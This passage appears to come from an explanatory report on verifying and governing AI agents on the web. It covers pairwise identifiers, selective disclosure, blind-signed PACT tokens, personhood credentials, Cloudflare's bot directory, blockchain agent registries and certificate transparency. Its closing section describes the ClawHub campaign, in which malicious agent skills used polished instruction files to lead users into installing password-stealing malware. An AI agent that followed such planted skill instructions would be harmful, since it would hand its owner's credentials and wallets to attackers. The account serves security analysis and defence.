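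A fraudster therefore needs to find only one careless firm. The same would be true for agents if shops accepted credentials from many issuers. A shop that trusted 20 issuers equally would be protected only by the checks of the least careful one. Issuers that charge for each credential also have little reason to refuse customers.

### How agents differ from bank customers

A person needs forged or stolen documents to get a second bank identity, but can create a second agent at almost no cost. Partly for this reason, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, call the comparison between KYC and KYA "fundamentally incomplete". They cite research on online reputation which found that where people can easily get new names, a community can do no better than to treat newcomers worse until they earn their standing. A trust score such as Experian's would involve the same choice, because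 giving new agents a good score would let a cheat always start again, while giving them a bad one would penalise honest newcomers.

Linking agents to a verified person would reduce this problem, since a thousand agents registered to Ana would share her record. But this works only if the scheme checks people well, and only where sellers require the link. Gong points out that public blockchains already let software trade without opening an account, while a bank would put the same agent's owner through its usual checks.

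Agents can also change after approval while their credentials stay valid. If Visa approves an agent in March and the operator replaces its model in April, the shop won't see any difference in the signature.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that evidence about an agent apply only to a particular combination of model, tools, permissions and controls, and expire after a set period or when one of them changes significantly. Minor changes would need only a partial retest, or none. This is more rigorous than KYC, but an operator that updates its agents every week would have to test them constantly or persuade someone that most updates are minor.

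The third difference is that an agent has no legal standing. A bank customer can sign a contract, owe money and go to prison. Gong emphasises that a person or company stays legally responsible even when software makes the decisions. Hu and colleagues add that the threat of a bad reputation may not deter an agent. They conclude that governance should rely on controls that restrict agents in advance, rather than on ratings and punishments afterwards.

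This objection is a serious problem for trust scores, which are supposed to reward good agents and discourage bad ones. It matters less for schemes that identify the principal, who can still be embarrassed, sued or refused service. It hardly applies to spending limits, because the company checking the payment can refuse an order over the limit whether or not the agent cares about its reputation.

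## Can an agent be traceable without exposing its user?

Suppose Ana's agent shows the same permanent number to every site it visits. If the agent cheats a seller, the seller can report the number to the operator, which can find Ana. But the sites can also use the number to match their records. In one week the agent buys a washing machine, renews a prescription and reads a law firm's pages on divorce. The marketplace needs Ana's name and address to deliver the washing machine, so if the three sites combine their records, they all learn which medicine Ana takes and that she may be leaving her husband.

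Websites track people with cookies, but a user can delete a cookie. Ana's identifier would have to be harder to delete to be much use against cheats. An agent may also leave its identifier in many more places than a person would. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, gives the example of an agent that reads menus on 1,000 restaurant websites to choose one dinner, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*.

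Victims don't always need to know the user's name, though. A forum that receives spam needs to keep the spammer out, whoever it is, while a seller who is owed £400 needs to know who to sue.

### A different number for each site

An operator can give Ana a separate identifier for each site. It combines her account number, the site's name and a secret key, and runs them through a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The results might look like this:

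| Site | Ana's identifier | Ben's identifier |
|---|---|---|
| market.example | 8c41... | e07b... |
| pharmacy.example | 2f9d... | 51aa... |

The same inputs always give the same result, so the marketplace sees 8c41 whenever Ana's agent returns, and can block that identifier without blocking Ben. The pharmacy sees 2f9d and can't tell that it belongs to the same person. If the function didn't use a secret key, a site could run every possible account number through it until one produced 8c41. OpenID Connect already offers identifiers like these, called "pairwise", for ordinary logins.

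The operator can still link all of Ana's visits because it knows who she is and where her agent went. The same knowledge lets it deal with abuse across sites. If ten forums each report a different identifier, the operator can work out that all ten belong to Ben and close his account. If the operator does nothing, every forum has to catch Ben separately.

The method also can't hide what the agent reveals. Ana has to give the marketplace her address to have the washing machine delivered, so site-specific identifiers protect her best when her agent is only browsing.

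### Proving one fact

Sometimes a site needs to know something about Ana but not who she is. A wine shop has to know that she is over 18, while her digital driving licence also contains her name, address and date of birth. With *selective disclosure*, her agent can prove her age alone:

1. The licensing office adds a long random number to each field, takes a fingerprint of each field with its number, and signs the list of fingerprints.
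2. The agent sends the shop the signed list, the field "over 18: yes" and that field's random number.
3. The shop calculates the fingerprint, finds it on the list and checks the office's signature.

The random numbers prevent guessing. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so without the random numbers the shop could try every possible birthday until it found a match.

But the signed list is the same each time, so two shops that both receive it can recognise Ana by it. She can avoid this by carrying many credentials and using each one once. Or her phone can produce a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows the shop that she has a validly signed credential with that field, without revealing the signature or anything else in the credential.

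### A sealed identity

A seller who wants to sue Ana needs her name. In a sealed-identity scheme, the credential contains her encrypted name and a proof that it is the name the issuer checked. The seller can't read the name, but can ask whoever has the decryption key to decrypt it.

A single keyholder could open everyone's credentials, so designers can split the key. Suppose the key is the number 7. The software picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 7 + 5x. The operator gets the point at x = 1, which is 12. A court office gets the point at x = 2, which is 17, and a privacy regulator gets the point at x = 3, which is 22. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key where x = 0. For the operator and the court office, the calculation is

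12 − (17 − 12) = 7.

A single point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could match any key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.

The mathematics ensures that the seal can be opened only if two keyholders agree, but it can't ensure that they have a good reason. If one government can give orders to both, the seal offers little protection from that government. Keyholders in different countries would be safer for Ana, but a seller with a £400 claim would probably give up before getting them to cooperate.

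### Trusted Agent Delegation

On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the iris-scanning credential World ID, proposed a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the proposal. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the post's central rule is that an intermediary between users and sites should not change their business relationship or security duties. The post mainly covers agents that run on an operator's servers rather than on the user's device.

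Cloudflare uses the example of Ezra, a fictional assistant with four clients. The framework would make a difference to a bank that catches one of those clients guessing passwords. It has four levels of identification, and a site can ask for more identification when the risk is higher.

| Level | What the site receives | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No information about the user | Ban Ezra, or put up with the guessing |
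| Session | A link between the requests in one session | End that session, though the client can start another |
| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | Ban the client until they open a new account |
| Unique | A lasting identifier from a third party, such as a government ID or World ID | Ban the person, even under a new account |

The "unique" level is the most useful against cheats but also the most dangerous for privacy. Biometric Update cautions that persistent identifiers could let services link a person's activity. How much they could link depends on the credential. A passport number is the same on every site, but a credential that proves someone is a distinct person can produce a different number for each one. The coalition still has to take such questions to the IETF.

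Cloudflare offers something similar in early access. Its Account Abuse Protection feature marks logins and sign-ups that come from personal agents and lets a site block one *hashed user ID*, a fingerprint that stands for an account, without blocking the agent's other users. But hashing alone doesn't prevent tracking. If a company used the same inputs and key for every site, each user would have the same fingerprint everywhere.

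The framework also requires operators to act when a site reports an abusive user, much as email providers act on spam reports. This may be the most practical way to make agents traceable, because the operator can stop the user without telling the site who the user is. But the operator then has to punish its own customers based on reports from sites it doesn't know. Cloudflare plans to require evidence that operators act on these reports before it gives them verified status, though it has set no date.

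It isn't clear how many people would accept the higher levels. Biometric Update cites a European survey by the identity company Signicat in which only 15% of 4,050 consumers said they would trust AI to use their digital identity.

### Private Access Control Tokens

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) are meant to avoid a lasting identifier. Cloudflare announced the project on 22 June 2026 with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. A site that has good reason to think Ana is a real person, such as a shop where she has bought things for years, could issue her anonymous tokens. Her browser could then use them on other sites to show that a person is involved, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*.

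Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* (2026) describes the exchange. The site tells the browser which issuers it accepts. The browser disguises, or *blinds*, a token and sends it to one of those issuers. If the issuer is satisfied, it signs the blinded token. The browser removes the disguise and sends the site the signed token, and the site checks the signature with the issuer's public key.

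Toy RSA numbers show how someone can sign a message without seeing it. With the same keys as before (33 and 3 public, 7 private), the ordinary signature on "4" is 16. To get it blindly, the browser picks a secret number, 2, and calculates

4 × 2³ = 32.

The issuer signs 32 in the usual way, and the result is again 32. The browser divides this by its secret number and gets 16, the correct signature on "4". The issuer has seen only 32, which could also have come from the message "5" and the secret number 7, since 5 × 7³ = 1,715 also leaves a remainder of 32. So when the token later turns up at a website, the issuer can't tell whose it was.

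The site therefore learns that an issuer vouched for this visitor, but not the visitor's name or which other sites they have visited. TechSpot (2026) adds that, in theory, the site doesn't learn which issuer vouched. Hiding the issuer would require more than the exchange above, because a site that checks a signature with one issuer's key knows which issuer signed.

A blinded token isn't tied to Ana, so she could sell it. The designers deal with this mainly by limiting how much anyone can do with it. Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) argues that bots do harm by working on a scale no person could, so a site needs only a guarantee that each visitor will stay within its limit. Prosopo says the design draws on Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), which contain a hidden count of the remaining credit. The browser can prove that it has enough credit, and spend some, without revealing the balance. A draft specification,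 the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026), also aims to let a site cancel a credential immediately under its own policy.

Suppose a site allows each credential 1,000 pages a day and a scraper wants a million. The scraper needs

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 credentials.

At $2 each, they would cost $2,000. That may put off someone who copies recipes, but probably not someone who resells concert tickets. A limit on volume also does nothing about a single fraudulent order.

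PACT has no launch date, and Apple has not joined. In August Microsoft began testing a setting in its Edge browser that lets a CAPTCHA completed on one site count on another. Prosopo says the setting follows the same pattern as PACT, though the report Prosopo relies on doesn't mention PACT.

### Limiting agents per person

A PACT token may rest on something as simple as an email address, and many people have several. A *personhood credential* is stricter, with two requirements set out in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). The issuer must give each person at most one credential, and the holder must appear to each site under a different pseudonym that neither the sites nor the issuer can link to the others. The issuer might check a passport in person or scan an iris, but the site doesn't see the passport or the scan.

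This limits Sybil attacks because someone who opens many accounts still counts as one person. Biometric Update reports that World, the project behind World ID, already offers developers a kit that lets verified people lend their proof of personhood to agents.

Suppose a marketplace allows three agents per person. Ana's phone stores a secret number linked to her credential. For each agent, the phone calculates an identifier from that secret, the marketplace's name and a slot number. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the secret belongs to a valid credential and that the slot is 1, 2 or 3.

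| What Ana registers | Slot | Identifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | 1 | a93e... | Accepted |
| Selling agent | 2 | 47d0... | Accepted |
| Price-watching agent | 3 | c215... | Accepted |
| Fourth agent | 1 | a93e... | Refused, because the identifier is in use |
| Fourth agent | 4 | 6b08... | Refused, because the proof fails |

The marketplace has enforced its limit without learning Ana's name, or even that the three agents belong to one person. But if the selling agent cheats, the marketplace can ban only that agent. If Ana had a single pseudonym for the whole marketplace, the marketplace could ban all three agents at once, but it could also link everything they did there to one person.

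With this limit, the 500,000 accounts that one researcher registered on Moltbook would have required credentials from at least 166,667 people. The limit is looser if a site accepts several issuers, because each issuer checks only its own list. With four issuers, Ana could register 12 agents, and registering the same number of accounts would have taken 41,667 people.

### Lent and sold credentials

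The weak point is that people can sell their credentials. A student who never uses a marketplace can sell a credential for $20 and lose nothing when the marketplace bans it. Site-specific pseudonyms make selling less risky, since the ban doesn't follow the student to other sites. Issuers can make credentials expire so that the seller has to come back for a new check, but honest users then have to come back too.

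A post on the blog rud.is (2026) predicts that people will farm and trade PACT tokens. It argues that the obvious fix, tying tokens to approved hardware, would revive Web Environment Integrity, a plan Google dropped in 2023 after critics warned that sites could use it to block browsers they didn't approve of.

### Issuers under orders

Governments can pressure issuers and operators. An operator that calculates a separate identifier for each site can also trace those identifiers back to the user for a court. That helps the cheated seller, but a government might use the same procedure to identify a dissident. No design can give the seller's court this power and also guarantee that nobody will misuse it.

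Blind signatures avoid the problem because the issuer has no record of where anyone used a token, but the cheated seller can't trace anyone through the token either. A government could still order an issuer to refuse certain people, or to create credentials for people who don't exist. Prosopo points out that issuers can't publish a log of individual tokens without destroying the privacy the tokens are meant to provide. They can publish totals, which would expose 6 million credentials in a country of 5 million adults but probably not 10,000 extra ones.

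### People without a credential

Not everyone can get a credential. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Tools for Humanity says World ID has more than 40 million users and that it has verified nearly 20 million of them in person. Either number is a small fraction of the people online.

A user's device or browser may also prevent them from getting a PACT token. Prosopo assumes that tokens depend on evidence from the device, which it says would exclude many users, including those on desktop Linux, older Windows computers, some company laptops and the privacy browser Tor. Mozilla says hardware is only one option, and that an email address, a phone number or a paid subscription could also work. Mozilla is helping to design the system, while Prosopo sells a rival bot detector, so Mozilla is the better guide to how the system is meant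 to work. But each site will choose which evidence it accepts, and some may still insist on hardware.

A site can avoid excluding people by treating a token as evidence in a visitor's favour and ignoring its absence. It then needs another way to judge visitors without one. Alongside PACT, Cloudflare launched Precursor, which analyses mouse movements and other behaviour to tell people from agents. People without tokens may therefore be watched more closely than those who have them.

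### What the backers stand to gain

According to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026), Cloudflare's revenue grew 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $782.5 million, and Prince wants the company to be the front door of the agentic web. Tools for Humanity promotes World ID, an example of the framework's highest level. Sam Altman co-founded the company and also runs OpenAI, whose agents would need such credentials. The paper on personhood credentials has similar connections, as its authors include employees of OpenAI, Microsoft, the credential company SpruceID and a16z crypto, a fund that invests in digital identity.

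Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* replies that PACT and Web Bot Auth are open standards, and that site owners can choose other identity providers. This answers the charge that sites would have to buy from Cloudflare, but it doesn't settle who decides which issuers are accepted. One company can also still get most of the business that an open standard creates.

Privacy could also become something people pay for. Prince expects agents to make small payments to the sites they visit, and says a site may charge less if the agent explains its purpose. In his example, an agent planning a Hawaii holiday for a family of four might get in free because the request is useful for advertising. To get the discount, Ana's agent could reveal her plans even if it carried an anonymous token.

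## Who should keep the registers of agents?

A marketplace can't tell from a valid signature whether assistant.example is a large company or a site that a fraudster set up last night. An *agent register* is a list that links agents' identifiers to keys, owners or records of conduct, so the marketplace can look an agent up instead of investigating it. The card networks keep registers of the shopping agents they approve, while other registers would cover agents in general.

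Keeping a register involves four tasks, and each gives the keeper some power over the agents.

| Task | Example | How the keeper could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | Check Ana's operator and add it to the list | Turn away a competitor |
| Publish keys | Tell sites where to find the operator's public key | Send sites to an impostor's key |
| Record conduct | Note that the agent ignored a site's limits | Hide complaints about a paying customer |
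| Revoke | Remove the operator after a thief copies its key | Cut an honest operator off |

The more sites use a register, the more harm its keeper can do. Ana may not notice if one forum stops accepting her agent, but she needs a different agent if a fifth of the web does.

### Cloudflare's directory

Cloudflare's BotBase is a directory of the bots and agents the company knows about, including some that behave badly. Its public entries are short. The one for Cloudflare's own URL scanner gives the operator's name, the address of the scanner's keys and a note that only the operator controls the scanner. The scanner has "Verified" status, which Cloudflare itself awards.

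Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for verified status. The bot must identify itself reliably, with a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of network addresses or reverse DNS. It must also behave well, which includes keeping to a reasonable rate of requests and obeying robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a site's owner wants bots to avoid. An assistant like Ana's would count as an "intermediary" because many people use it, so Cloudflare's approval would cover the operator but not Ana.

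To apply, an operator fills in a form saying what the bot does, how it uses what it reads and who runs it. According to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*, yearly submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023, and Cloudflare has replaced its fully manual review with automatic checks. The software looks for duplicates, checks that the bot's name is specific enough, and tests whether the signature or address list works. A bot that passes every check can enter the directory right away, and an employee reviews the rest.

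These checks are good evidence that the operator controls the traffic, but much weaker evidence that it describes the bot honestly, so Cloudflare also has to watch what bots do afterwards. In October 2026 it announced a system for this, explaining in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) that identity alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Bots that ignore robots.txt or a site's requests to slow down will fall into lower trust bands, and each customer will choose the lowest band it accepts. The system has no start date yet, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*.

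Losing the status matters because Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. Even verified bots don't get in automatically. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, announced that from 15 September 2026, sites new to Cloudflare would by default block agents on pages with advertisements. For Ana's agent to read washing machine reviews on such a page, the site's owner would first have to change the setting. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". An operator that Cloudflare removed by mistake would suffer the same loss.

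Cloudflare also offers names for agents. An account holder can give an agent an address such as research.example.cloudflare.pay, so that merchants can tell whose agent it is. Papper says in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that agents don't have to use one, and Fortune adds that users can stay pseudonymous. But Verdict reports that businesses may refuse agents that don't identify themselves. If enough of them do, agents will need a name in practice.

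### State registers

Unlike Cloudflare, a government can tie an agent to a person or company that its courts can reach, and it already keeps registers of both. China's national standard for connecting agents provides for unified identity management, and Estonia plans to create identities for agents.

Both countries have experience with digital identity. China has long required online platforms to check who their users are. Since July 2025 it has also run a voluntary national service that can confirm a person's identity to an app without passing on the name. The app receives less information about the user, but the state may learn which apps the person uses. An agent register built the same way could keep Ana's name from the pharmacy while letting the government see that her agent had been there.

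Almost every resident of Estonia has an identity card with keys for logging in and signing documents. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the cards' chips that could let an attacker work out the private keys. That November the government suspended the certificates on about 760,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people, until their holders updated them. The suspension was a good example of how to revoke keys at scale, but a similar flaw in an agent register could stop most of a country's agents at once.

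If a state refuses to register an operator, the operator can usually challenge the refusal in court. That helps only where courts are willing to rule against the government, and a dissident's agent may most need registration in countries where courts are unwilling to do so.

A national list is also of limited use abroad. A British seller who receives an order from an Estonian agent has to decide whether Estonia's checks are good enough, and repeat this for every other country. The European Union has dealt with a similar problem for electronic signatures. Each member state publishes a list of the supervised companies that may issue the strongest type of certificate, and the other members accept those certificates. A government could likewise list only the issuers of agent credentials and let those issuers keep track of the agents. The list would be much shorter, and the government would not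 need to know which agent Ana uses.

### Registers that anyone can join

With a decentralised identifier, no company or government has to admit the agent. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, describe one version:

1. Whoever sets up the agent makes a key pair and records an identifier and the public key on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single one can rewrite it.
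2. An issuer checks some claim about the agent and signs a credential.
3. When another agent wants to check the credential, it sends a nonce, which the first agent signs along with the credential.
4. The second agent can also ask for evidence of the first one's current state, such as its workload.

This took seconds and cost less than a dollar in fees on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. However, the security analysis assumes that issuers do their job properly. Anyone can create an identifier, but a seller still has to decide which issuers to trust.

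ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, adds a place for ratings. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, describe its three parts as registries for identity, reputation and validation. An identity entry for Ana's assistant might look like this, with some fields left out:

```
On the blockchain
    number:       4182
    owner:        wallet 0x5c1e...
    file:         https://assistant.example/agent.json

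In the file
    name:         Shopping assistant
    description:  Finds and buys household goods
    contact:      https://assistant.example/agent
    wallet:       0x88fa...
    active:       yes
```

The owner writes everything in the file, including the claim that the agent is active. Nothing in the entry proves that the agent exists or that it can do a task such as buying a washing machine, so a count of entries can be misleading, as Moltbook's was. The entry is also a token that the owner can sell, so a cheat can buy an agent number with a good record.

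Any wallet can leave a rating except the owner's and those of operators the owner has approved. This rule is easy to get around, because anyone can open another wallet. Suppose ten real buyers give a dishonest agent 0 out of 100, and its owner uses 50 new wallets to give it 100 each. The average is

(50 × 100 + 10 × 0) ÷ 60 ≈ 83.

ERC-8004 has readers choose which reviewers to count. That is sensible, but most sellers don't know which wallets belong to honest buyers, so somebody would have to keep a list of reliable reviewers. That list would also be a register, and its keeper would have much of the power that the open design was meant to remove.

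A second standard, *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), has professional checkers carry out five checks, covering the agent's token contract, image, program code on the blockchain, website and wallet. Each check gives a risk score from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the average of the checks that apply. The standard is final. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards specifically for agents had reached that stage.

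The averaging is a mistake. Suppose a thief's agent has only a website, which scores 0, and a wallet linked to earlier thefts, which scores 100. Its overall score is

(0 + 100) ÷ 2 = 50,

which counts as "elevated" risk. The thief then adds a harmless image, contract and piece of code, each of which scores 0. The new score is

(0 + 100 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 20,

which counts as "low risk". The wallet is as suspicious as before, but a seller who sees only the overall score wouldn't know, because only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the detailed results. Using the worst score instead of the average would fix this. It wouldn't fix the larger gap, which is that none of the five checks looks at how the agent behaves when it buys something.

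### How public logs caught bad certificates

The web has had a similar problem with certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' keys. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. One was for Google's sites, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of around 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but didn't tell the public. The false Google certificate became known only at the end of August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

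Google engineers then designed *Certificate Transparency*, under which authorities record certificates in public logs:

1. Before issuing a certificate for market.example, the authority sends it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority includes these promises with the certificate, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack them.
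4. The owner of market.example watches the logs for its own name and asks the authority to revoke anything it didn't order.

Browsers reject certificates that aren't in the logs, so a forger has to log a forged certificate where the owner will see it. Authorities can still make mistakes, but the log can reduce the time before someone notices from weeks to a day or so.

The log's operator could also cheat by quietly removing an entry. To prevent this, the log combines the fingerprints of all its entries in pairs until a single number is left. A toy log might combine two numbers by multiplying the first by 3 and the second by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. With four entries whose fingerprints are 12, 45, 30 and 81, it gets:

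- 12 and 45 give 351, so 51;
- 30 and 81 give 657, so 57;
- 51 and 57 give 552, so 52.

The log's operator signs and publishes 52. If the operator later replaces the 30 with a 31, the final number becomes 73, and anyone who kept the old one can tell that something changed. To prove that 30 is in the log, the operator supplies only 81 and 51, which anyone can combine with the 30 to calculate 52. In a log with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 such numbers. Finding two entries with the same fingerprint would be easy in this toy version, but real logs use a hash function for which nobody can do so.

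The logs have worked, but somebody has to read them. In 2015 Google found in them a certificate for google.com that a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued without permission. An investigation found many more, and Chrome eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates. Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service, without asking Cloudflare. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until September 2025.

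Cloudflare's *Control starts with Transparency* presents these logs as a model for bot identities but does not specify who would issue the certificates. An agent register could log every admission, key change and removal. If an attacker persuaded the register's keeper to replace the key address of Ana's operator with one at evil.example, the operator could see the change and object. Outsiders could also check whether the keeper removes its competitors' agents faster than its own.

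A certificate log contains only issued certificates, so it won't show that a register turned a developer away unless the keeper also records refusals. A better design would give each applicant a signed receipt and publish the decision with a reason, so that a developer who waited six months for an answer could prove it. The log should list operators rather than individual agent instances, because it is permanent and an entry for each of a user's agents would expose that user.

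Someone also has to make the keeper of a register publish its records. Certificate authorities complied because Chrome rejects certificates that aren't publicly logged, and a certificate that Chrome rejects is almost worthless. A site owner who uses Cloudflare's directory has no similar power to make Cloudflare publish.

### Will a few companies decide which agents may use the web?

In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) fears that once sites can identify every bot, they will restrict access to a preapproved list and charge for a place on it. Large AI companies could pay, but researchers, archivists and startups might not be able to. Tech Policy Press makes much the same argument about Cloudflare's blocking of crawlers. Noble, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, does accept that aggressive bots can overload sites and that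 the IETF's work on signatures could help.

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, likes the signature method but objects to how Cloudflare runs its list. Operators had to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removed inactive bots until their traffic returned. A new agent has few users and therefore little traffic, and sites that block unlisted agents would keep its traffic low. Cloudflare has since changed its review process, so some of these details may be out of date.

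Cloudflare reasonably replies that site owners need a usable list and remain free to ignore it. A shop with two employees can't investigate hundreds of operators, and without a list it would probably block all bots or none. Papper compares unidentified agents to visitors who hide their location with a VPN. They aren't necessarily untrustworthy, but they have to prove themselves more.

Cloudflare has also proposed a format for registers that other people could keep. A register would be a list of the addresses where agents publish their keys, and Cloudflare hopes that many curators will write their own. For example, a university could keep a list of research crawlers, and a library could admit every crawler on it. A site could import several registers, and PPC Land reports that Cloudflare has published sample code for doing so. Each agent could also have a card with its operator's name, contact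 details and expected rate of requests.

This addresses the fear that only Cloudflare could keep a register, but it does less about the defaults. A shop owner who has never thought about agents will use Cloudflare's settings because the shop uses Cloudflare, and will never hear of the university's list. Certificates followed the same pattern. Anyone can start a certificate authority, but the makers of a few browsers and operating systems decide which ones to trust. This is tolerable partly because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, discusses applications and removals in public, where outsiders can object. Cloudflare could do the same with BotBase.

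Strict lists can also defeat their own purpose, because an operator whose agent can't get listed has a reason to hide it, and the agent can often pass as an ordinary browser. Lee and Becker similarly observe that an unfair advantage for established search companies gives newcomers an incentive to be evasive.

### Appeals, fees and agents run at home

Until 28 August 2026, operators who applied to Cloudflare's directory had to email support to find out what had happened to their application. They can now see its status and the reason for a rejection, correct the form and apply again. Cloudflare hasn't said how long reviews take (PPC Land, 2026), and Laxman doesn't describe any appeal to someone outside the company.

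The lack of an outside appeal matters most when the facts are in dispute. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, accusing it of disguising its crawlers to reach sites that didn't want to be crawled. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's. Cloudflare had collected the evidence, judged it and imposed the penalty, and it also sells the product that does the blocking. Cloudflare may well have been right, but its finding would have been easier to believe if an independent reviewer had confirmed it.

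Nobody can refuse to register an agent on the open registers, so operators have no refusals to appeal. But an honest operator who receives a false rating can post a reply and can't make anyone remove the rating.

Fees seem to be a smaller obstacle so far. Laxman mentions none for Cloudflare's directory, although operators apply through a Cloudflare account. Under ERC-8126, checkers may charge if they disclose their prices first. Since the agent's owner chooses the checker, a lenient checker may attract more business, as with TRUSTe's privacy seals. Web certificates used to cost money, until the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began giving them away in 2015. A nonprofit could also run the basic checks on agents for free.

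People who run an agent at home have the hardest time getting it registered. Suppose Ana installs an open-source agent on her own computer to shop for a washing machine. Address lists don't cover agents like hers, so she would have to buy a domain name, publish a key there, sign each request and apply to Cloudflare as the operator. That is a lot of work for one purchase, and a traffic minimum could still keep her out. A cloudflare.pay name would be easier, but it would make her depend on Cloudflare, which she was trying to avoid.

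Lee and Becker concede that their system may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable". *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, a draft by Rescorla and Barnes (2026), describes an alternative that would let a site recognise the bots it wants, and limit how much they do, without tying a request to a particular sender. A site could also let unregistered agents read a few pages a minute and require registration only for faster access. Ana's agent could then compare washing machines without being registered, while a scraper copying the whole catalogue would have to apply.

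## What would an openly governed agent platform publish?

Even if every agent on a marketplace had a valid credential, Ana could get a bad deal. The marketplace decides which of 40 washing machines to show her agent first, and it may favour the seller that pays the highest commission. Ana can learn about such decisions only if the platform publishes them or someone investigates.

There is no agreed list of what an agent platform should publish. The table gives one possible list, based on what EU law already requires of online platforms and on what went wrong at Moltbook and at ClawHub, a store of add-ons for agents.

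| What the platform publishes | Question an outsider could then answer | Who can check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Admission rules, with the numbers of applications and refusals | Does the platform turn away its competitors? | Anyone can test the rules by applying, but the totals rest on the platform's word |
| Numbers of registered agents, active agents and distinct owners | Do 300 good reviews come from 300 owners or from three? | Outsiders can often count active agents, but the number of owners rests on the platform's word |
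| Ranking factors and paid placements | Why does this seller come first? | Researchers can run tests with trial listings |
| Owners, investors and income from listed agents | Does the platform profit from the agents it recommends? | Company registers show some owners, but private deals rest on the platform's word |
| Removals with reasons, and the results of appeals | Do large customers get away with things that small ones don't? | Owners can check their own cases, but the totals rest on the platform's word |
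| Security incidents, with dates and what was exposed | Could someone have altered my agent's messages last week? | Mostly the platform's word, unless a researcher or victim finds out |
| Data for researchers | Are the platform's other figures right? | Researchers, by using the data |
| Reports by outside auditors | Has anyone independent seen the internal records? | Readers can check who the auditor was, but have to trust the findings |

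The number of owners matters because one operator can run a fleet of agents that look like many independent agents agreeing, as Tran (2026) warns in *Lessons from Moltbook*.

Figures on removals need more care. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 agents in a year, receives 200 appeals and reverses 120 of the removals. Its error rate might seem to be

120 ÷ 200 = 60%, or 120 ÷ 10,000 = 1.2%.

The first figure is probably too high, because owners with a good case are more likely to appeal, and the second is probably too low, because many of them don't. An auditor could get a much better estimate by reviewing 400 removals picked at random. If 40 of them were mistakes, the error rate would be about 10%, give or take three percentage points.

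### How malicious add-ons got into ClawHub

ClawHub offers *skills* for OpenClaw agents. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task such as managing a calendar. The agent follows the instructions with whatever access its owner has given it, which may include email, files and passwords. In early 2026 a publisher needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to post a skill, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

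Around the end of January, Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the store with the help of an OpenClaw agent. Koi (2026) reports that 341 of them, or about 12%, were malicious, and that 335 of those seemed to come from a single campaign. The attack usually went like this:

1. The attacker published a skill with professional-looking documentation and an attractive name, such as "solana-wallet-tracker", or a misspelling of ClawHub's own name.
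2. The documentation said that the skill needed another program in order to work.
3. On a Mac, the user pasted in a command that installed Atomic Stealer, which takes passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, the user downloaded a password-protected file, which antivirus scanners couldn't look inside.

Other researchers got very different totals. Paul McCarty found 386 malicious skills in the first days of February. The security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts by 5 February. But *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, identified only 49 as likely malicious, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand. The store was growing quickly, and the researchers used different methods. The 76 include copies of the same skill under different names and leave out skills the team had no time to review. Only ClawHub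 had the full upload history, so it was in the best position to publish a reliable count.

Of the twelve accounts Antiy identified, one published 677 of the malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that no marketplace tied publishers to a verified identity, so these accounts looked like any other new account. Verification would have made it harder to open twelve accounts. Limiting how many skills a new account could publish would have been simpler, and would have worked even if the attacker had used a stolen identity.

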